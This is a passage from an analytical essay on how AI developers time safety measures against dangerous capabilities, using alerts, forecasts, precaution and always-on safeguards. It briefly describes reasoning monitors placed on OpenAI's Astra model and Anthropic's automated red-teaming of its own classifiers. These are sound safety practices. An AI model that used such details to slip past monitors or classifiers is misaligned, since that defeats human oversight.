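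Anthropic would always get some notice, because the buffer was wider than the interval between tests. In the earlier example, the danger level is 600 units of effective compute, and models set off the tests from 100 units upward. The worst case is a test at 99 units followed by one at 396. Effective compute then has to grow about 1.5 times to reach the danger level, which takes about a month and a half at 24-fold growth a year. Google DeepMind's sixfold interval left almost no time. But even the fast case for deployment safeguards takes 4.5 months, so Anthropic would still have had to pause if the warning came late.

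The method only works if the developer can design a test that models trigger at a known distance below the dangerous capability level. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year on a page it still maintains (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic elicitation methods such as step-by-step reasoning. In one domain, it hadn't designed the tests around the sixfold buffer because its techniques weren't "capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had used observation and rough estimates. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. A model like Claude Mythos Preview, which made about seven months of ordinary progress in one step, would require such predictions.

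Anthropic then dropped the sixfold buffer. It kept the fourfold testing interval but extended the three-month one to six months, because testing every three months had led its teams to prioritize frequency over quality. Without the buffer, it had to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds, with no number defining "far enough".

The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and has neither the buffer nor an interval in effective compute. Instead, it sets deadlines for reporting on risk. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. These deadlines require Anthropic to explain the risks of models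 it already has, but they don't trigger work on safeguards for the next one.

In October 2024, Anthropic also turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint", which is close to an alert. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds below the one for automated AI research, with less demanding safeguards.

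### Forecasts

In June 2025, OpenAI forecast that coming models would reach High capability in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats. The forecast came true about a month later, with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes tests that the company runs during training to measure a model's abilities early and regularly.

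OpenAI made a similar forecast for cybersecurity in December. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that scores on hacking challenges had risen from 27 percent with GPT-5 in August to 76 percent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue, so it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High' levels". Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the company was particularly struck by how much longer its models could work on their own, which makes brute-force attacks more practical.

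That forecast was right too. By August 2026, OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, as High for cyber. However, neither forecast gave a date or a probability. If a company keeps predicting that an upcoming model will reach a level, it will probably be right eventually, so two correct forecasts are weak evidence of how well OpenAI can predict the timing.

The vagueness matters less for planning. If a company treats every new model as a possible High model, it begins preparing before a test result requires it, and a mistaken forecast means it did some work early. The method fails when the company forecasts the wrong level. OpenAI's December 2025 cyber forecast gave no date for Critical, the level above High. Eight months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next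 frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations.

Anthropic has included forecasts in its threshold for automated AI research, which it considers met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automation. The doubling applies to progress in capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. If effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would produce two years' growth in one, or about 81-fold.

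On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared successive versions of the company's stock market filing. Anthropic based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. A company can reasonably reach both conclusions, because one is about a single model and the other is about where its research is heading.

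Anthropic had good reason to let expectations count, because much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, such as benchmark trends, which show faster progress only after the research behind it has finished. It also told investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

Even so, the finding may have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, almost four months earlier. Zinner reports that METR calculated that Anthropic's unpublished figures implied progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of double. But most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by that date.

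Outsiders also have trouble checking a threshold that depends on what a company expects. METR could examine the data on past acceleration, but Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it stopped METR from publishing forecasts for future models. A company could use the same freedom to declare a threshold met early when that suits it, or to delay doing so because the forecast is uncertain.

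### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

A developer can also apply safeguards as soon as it loses confidence that a model is safe without them. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, the company could deploy or store a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds. Otherwise, including when it was unsure, the company had to apply the stronger ASL-3 safeguards and confirm in a further assessment that they were enough. Claude Opus 4 was the first model to get the ASL-3 safeguards.

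Such a rule is useful when test results are inconclusive, a problem Anthropic (2026) described when it announced version 3.0 of its policy in February. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, and the results no longer supported a strong argument that the risk was either low or high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". A long laboratory trial it had supported did not settle the question.

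A precautionary rule determines what a developer does in that zone, but it gives the developer no time to build safeguards, which must already exist when the doubt arises. Anthropic had them ready for Opus 4 because it had started much earlier. In October 2024 it said its teams were "currently developing and building" its ASL-3 deployment safeguards, including real-time classifiers and slower monitoring behind them. It activated them in May 2025, so the work took at least seven months. That minimum is between the 4.5 and 10 months estimated earlier for the fast and slow cases.

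OpenAI was missing some safeguards when it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached Critical capability. It defines Critical as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from only a general goal. In response, the company began adding isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, and stronger encryption and protection for the weights. It also set up monitors that read the model's reasoning during training and testing and trigger a security response to interrupt dangerous activity. Meanwhile, it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

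That pause was fairly narrow, since work that met the requirements could continue, but it still somewhat slowed OpenAI's progress on its next leading model. The security work also began after the model existed, so it could not undo any earlier theft of the weights.

OpenAI's rule is not to release a model at High until the company is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who can delay the release, limit who gets the model or switch off some features. Delaying the release is an effective last resort against misuse by customers, but it doesn't make the safeguards any quicker to build.

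Acting as a precaution can also make it harder to persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it was applying safeguards to models that it could not show were dangerous, which it found made "a weak external case" for asking others to do the same. An alert has the same weakness because it also goes off before anyone can prove the danger.

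The rule has become less strict. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argued that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concluded that being honest about such limits is better than maintaining promises a company won't fulfil, but raised the concern that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

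The earlier rule had put pressure on the company to prepare. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who worked with METR on the original idea, describes the first goal of these policies as creating "forcing functions" that would make developers work urgently on safeguards. If a company can't train or release its next model without certain safeguards, its engineers have a strong reason to finish them, and that reason weakens as it becomes easier to proceed without them. Anthropic credits the old policy with driving its work on classifiers.

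### Safeguards that stay on

A developer can also make sure a safeguard is ready by keeping it on all the time. In its current policy, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, with classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. It therefore no longer needs a test to decide when to start applying them. For the more advanced threat of novel weapons, it plans to extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of request.

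OpenAI did something similar before its biology forecast came true. By June 2025 it had put monitors for suspicious biological activity on all products that used its frontier models, and had rolled out early versions of its full protections on models such as o3, which it still rated below High. Running them on real traffic helped the company improve the technical systems and fix problems in how human reviewers handled flagged conversations. Such problems are difficult to find in a laboratory, and a developer that first turns on its safeguards for a dangerous model has to find them when the model can already cause serious harm.

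In the distance formula, this earlier work increases w, the build time already saved. If a running system lets a developer extend safeguards in 4.5 months instead of building them in 10, w is 5.5 months. At 24-fold growth a year, the developer needs a buffer about 4.3 times smaller.

A developer can also improve its safeguards on a schedule that doesn't depend on test results, as Anthropic does with the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal on 19 February 2026 of finding ways around its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would meet the target date of 1 January 2027. It built an automated system and completed the goal on 6 October, seven and a half months after setting it.

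Goals with deadlines get work started early and let outsiders see whether the company finished on time. But Anthropic describes them as "not hard commitments". A date chosen in February may also be unrelated to when a dangerous model arrives, so a developer could meet every deadline and still not have safeguards ready in time.

Permanent safeguards can fail in a similar way, by becoming too weak without anyone noticing, because engineers design them for known threats and for models of a certain strength. Anthropic's classifiers were already running when it announced its pause in general releases in November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A developer therefore still needs tests, but it can use them to decide when to strengthen its safeguards instead of when to switch them on.

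Cost limits how far a developer can take this approach. Anthropic found ASL-3 affordable, but it warned that without help from governments and competitors, a company might be unable to provide the protections more capable models would need. Filters also block some legitimate research for as long as they stay on.

Reports can be a permanent safeguard that takes little effort. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its AI research thresholds, but said that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and subjective. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it could start the analysis without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

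### What the rules require

Governments have begun to require written safety frameworks. Anthropic's February announcement cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's codes of practice as examples. None of the rules examined here requires an alert level below the danger level, or a minimum lead time for building safeguards.

Companies can sign the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards each tier would call for, and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or as probabilities. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they also have to include a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation and later gains in capability.

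The Code therefore requires two of the three quantities in the distance calculation, the expected arrival time and the margin for error, but not the time needed to build the safeguards. It also doesn't require a company to start building them once the remaining time is shorter than the time needed. A company could forecast that its models will reach a new tier in six months, estimate that the safeguards will take ten months, and still meet the forecasting requirement. It would have difficulty later, when it had to show that the model's risk was acceptable.

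California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, explain how they set and assess their capability thresholds, and follow what they have written. They may use several tiers but don't have to. Because California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the law makes a specific alert rule more credible, but it also gives companies a reason not to write one. A company that promised to finish its safeguards eight months before its models reached a critical capability level would take on a legal risk that a competitor with vaguer wording would not.

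Industry guidance is looser still. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) found that its members' cyber thresholds had converged on two dangers: models that significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that can carry out complete attacks alone. Members differ on how many levels to set. In January 2026, Microsoft had four, ranging from gathering public information to helping experts attack well-defended targets, while the Forum listed one for Google DeepMind.

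The Forum notes that lower tiers can trigger action "well before intolerable risk levels are reached". OpenAI gave a similar reason for the graded levels in its first framework. It rated o1-preview Medium for biological risk in September 2024, ten months before it treated a model as High. But OpenAI could still sell a model rated Medium as usual. A lower tier works as an alert only if reaching it obliges the company to start on the safeguards for the next tier. The Forum doesn't ask its members to do that. The Forum also considers it unclear what combination of evidence should establish that a model has crossed a threshold.

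### Combining the methods

A forecast can be made as early as the developer likes, whereas an alert depends on an observation that may come too late. Because the forecast can be wrong, a developer can use both and start safeguard work when either the forecast or the alert first calls for it.

Suppose a developer needs eight months to build safeguards and forecasts that a model will become dangerous in month 14. If it relies on the forecast, it starts work in month 6. It also has an alert that goes off six months before a model reaches the danger level. The table shows when the safeguards would be ready if the dangerous model arrived much earlier or somewhat later than forecast.

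| What starts the work | Danger arrives in month 8 | Danger arrives in month 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | Ready in month 14, six months late | Ready in month 14, four months early |
| Alert alone | Ready in month 10, two months late | Ready in month 20, two months late |
| Whichever comes first | Ready in month 10, two months late | Ready in month 14, four months early |
| Whichever comes first, with two months of work already done | Ready in month 8, on time | Ready in month 12, six months early |

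The alert limits the damage if the forecast predicts dangerous capabilities too late, and the forecast makes up for a short buffer when progress is slower. Permanent safeguards close the remaining gap by reducing the work left to do. Without that head start, the developer should, as a precaution, withhold or restrict the model for the two months until the safeguards are ready.

These combinations help only when the methods fail for different reasons. If a developer bases its forecast on the same weak tests as its alert, both will be late. A forecast based on general capability or industry-wide trends offers more protection, although it may miss an unusual gain in one dangerous skill.

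| What goes wrong | Methods that fail | What can cover the failure |
|---|---|---|
| A model crosses the whole buffer between tests | Alerts and fixed intervals | Forecasts, or safeguards that are already on |
| Tests understate what the model can do | Alerts, fixed intervals, and precaution based on those tests | Forecasts from other evidence, or safeguards that are already on |
| Progress is faster than forecast | Forecasts | Alerts with frequent tests |
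| Evidence neither shows nor excludes danger | Any rule that waits for proof | Precaution, if the safeguards exist |
| Existing safeguards are too weak for the new model | Precaution and permanent safeguards | An alert or forecast for the next level, or a delayed release |
| Nobody has defined the danger | Every method tied to a named capability | Broad monitoring of how people use the model, but only in part |

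The best combination also depends on the type of safeguard. Weight security can take 9 to 21 months before release, which is longer than the warning most alerts are likely to give, so a developer should start it based on a forecast and accept that it may finish early. Deployment filters are quicker to extend, and they improve with use, so it makes sense to keep a basic version running and strengthen it after an alert. Access restrictions need the least preparation, and a developer can hold them in reserve until it can't rule out that a model is dangerous.
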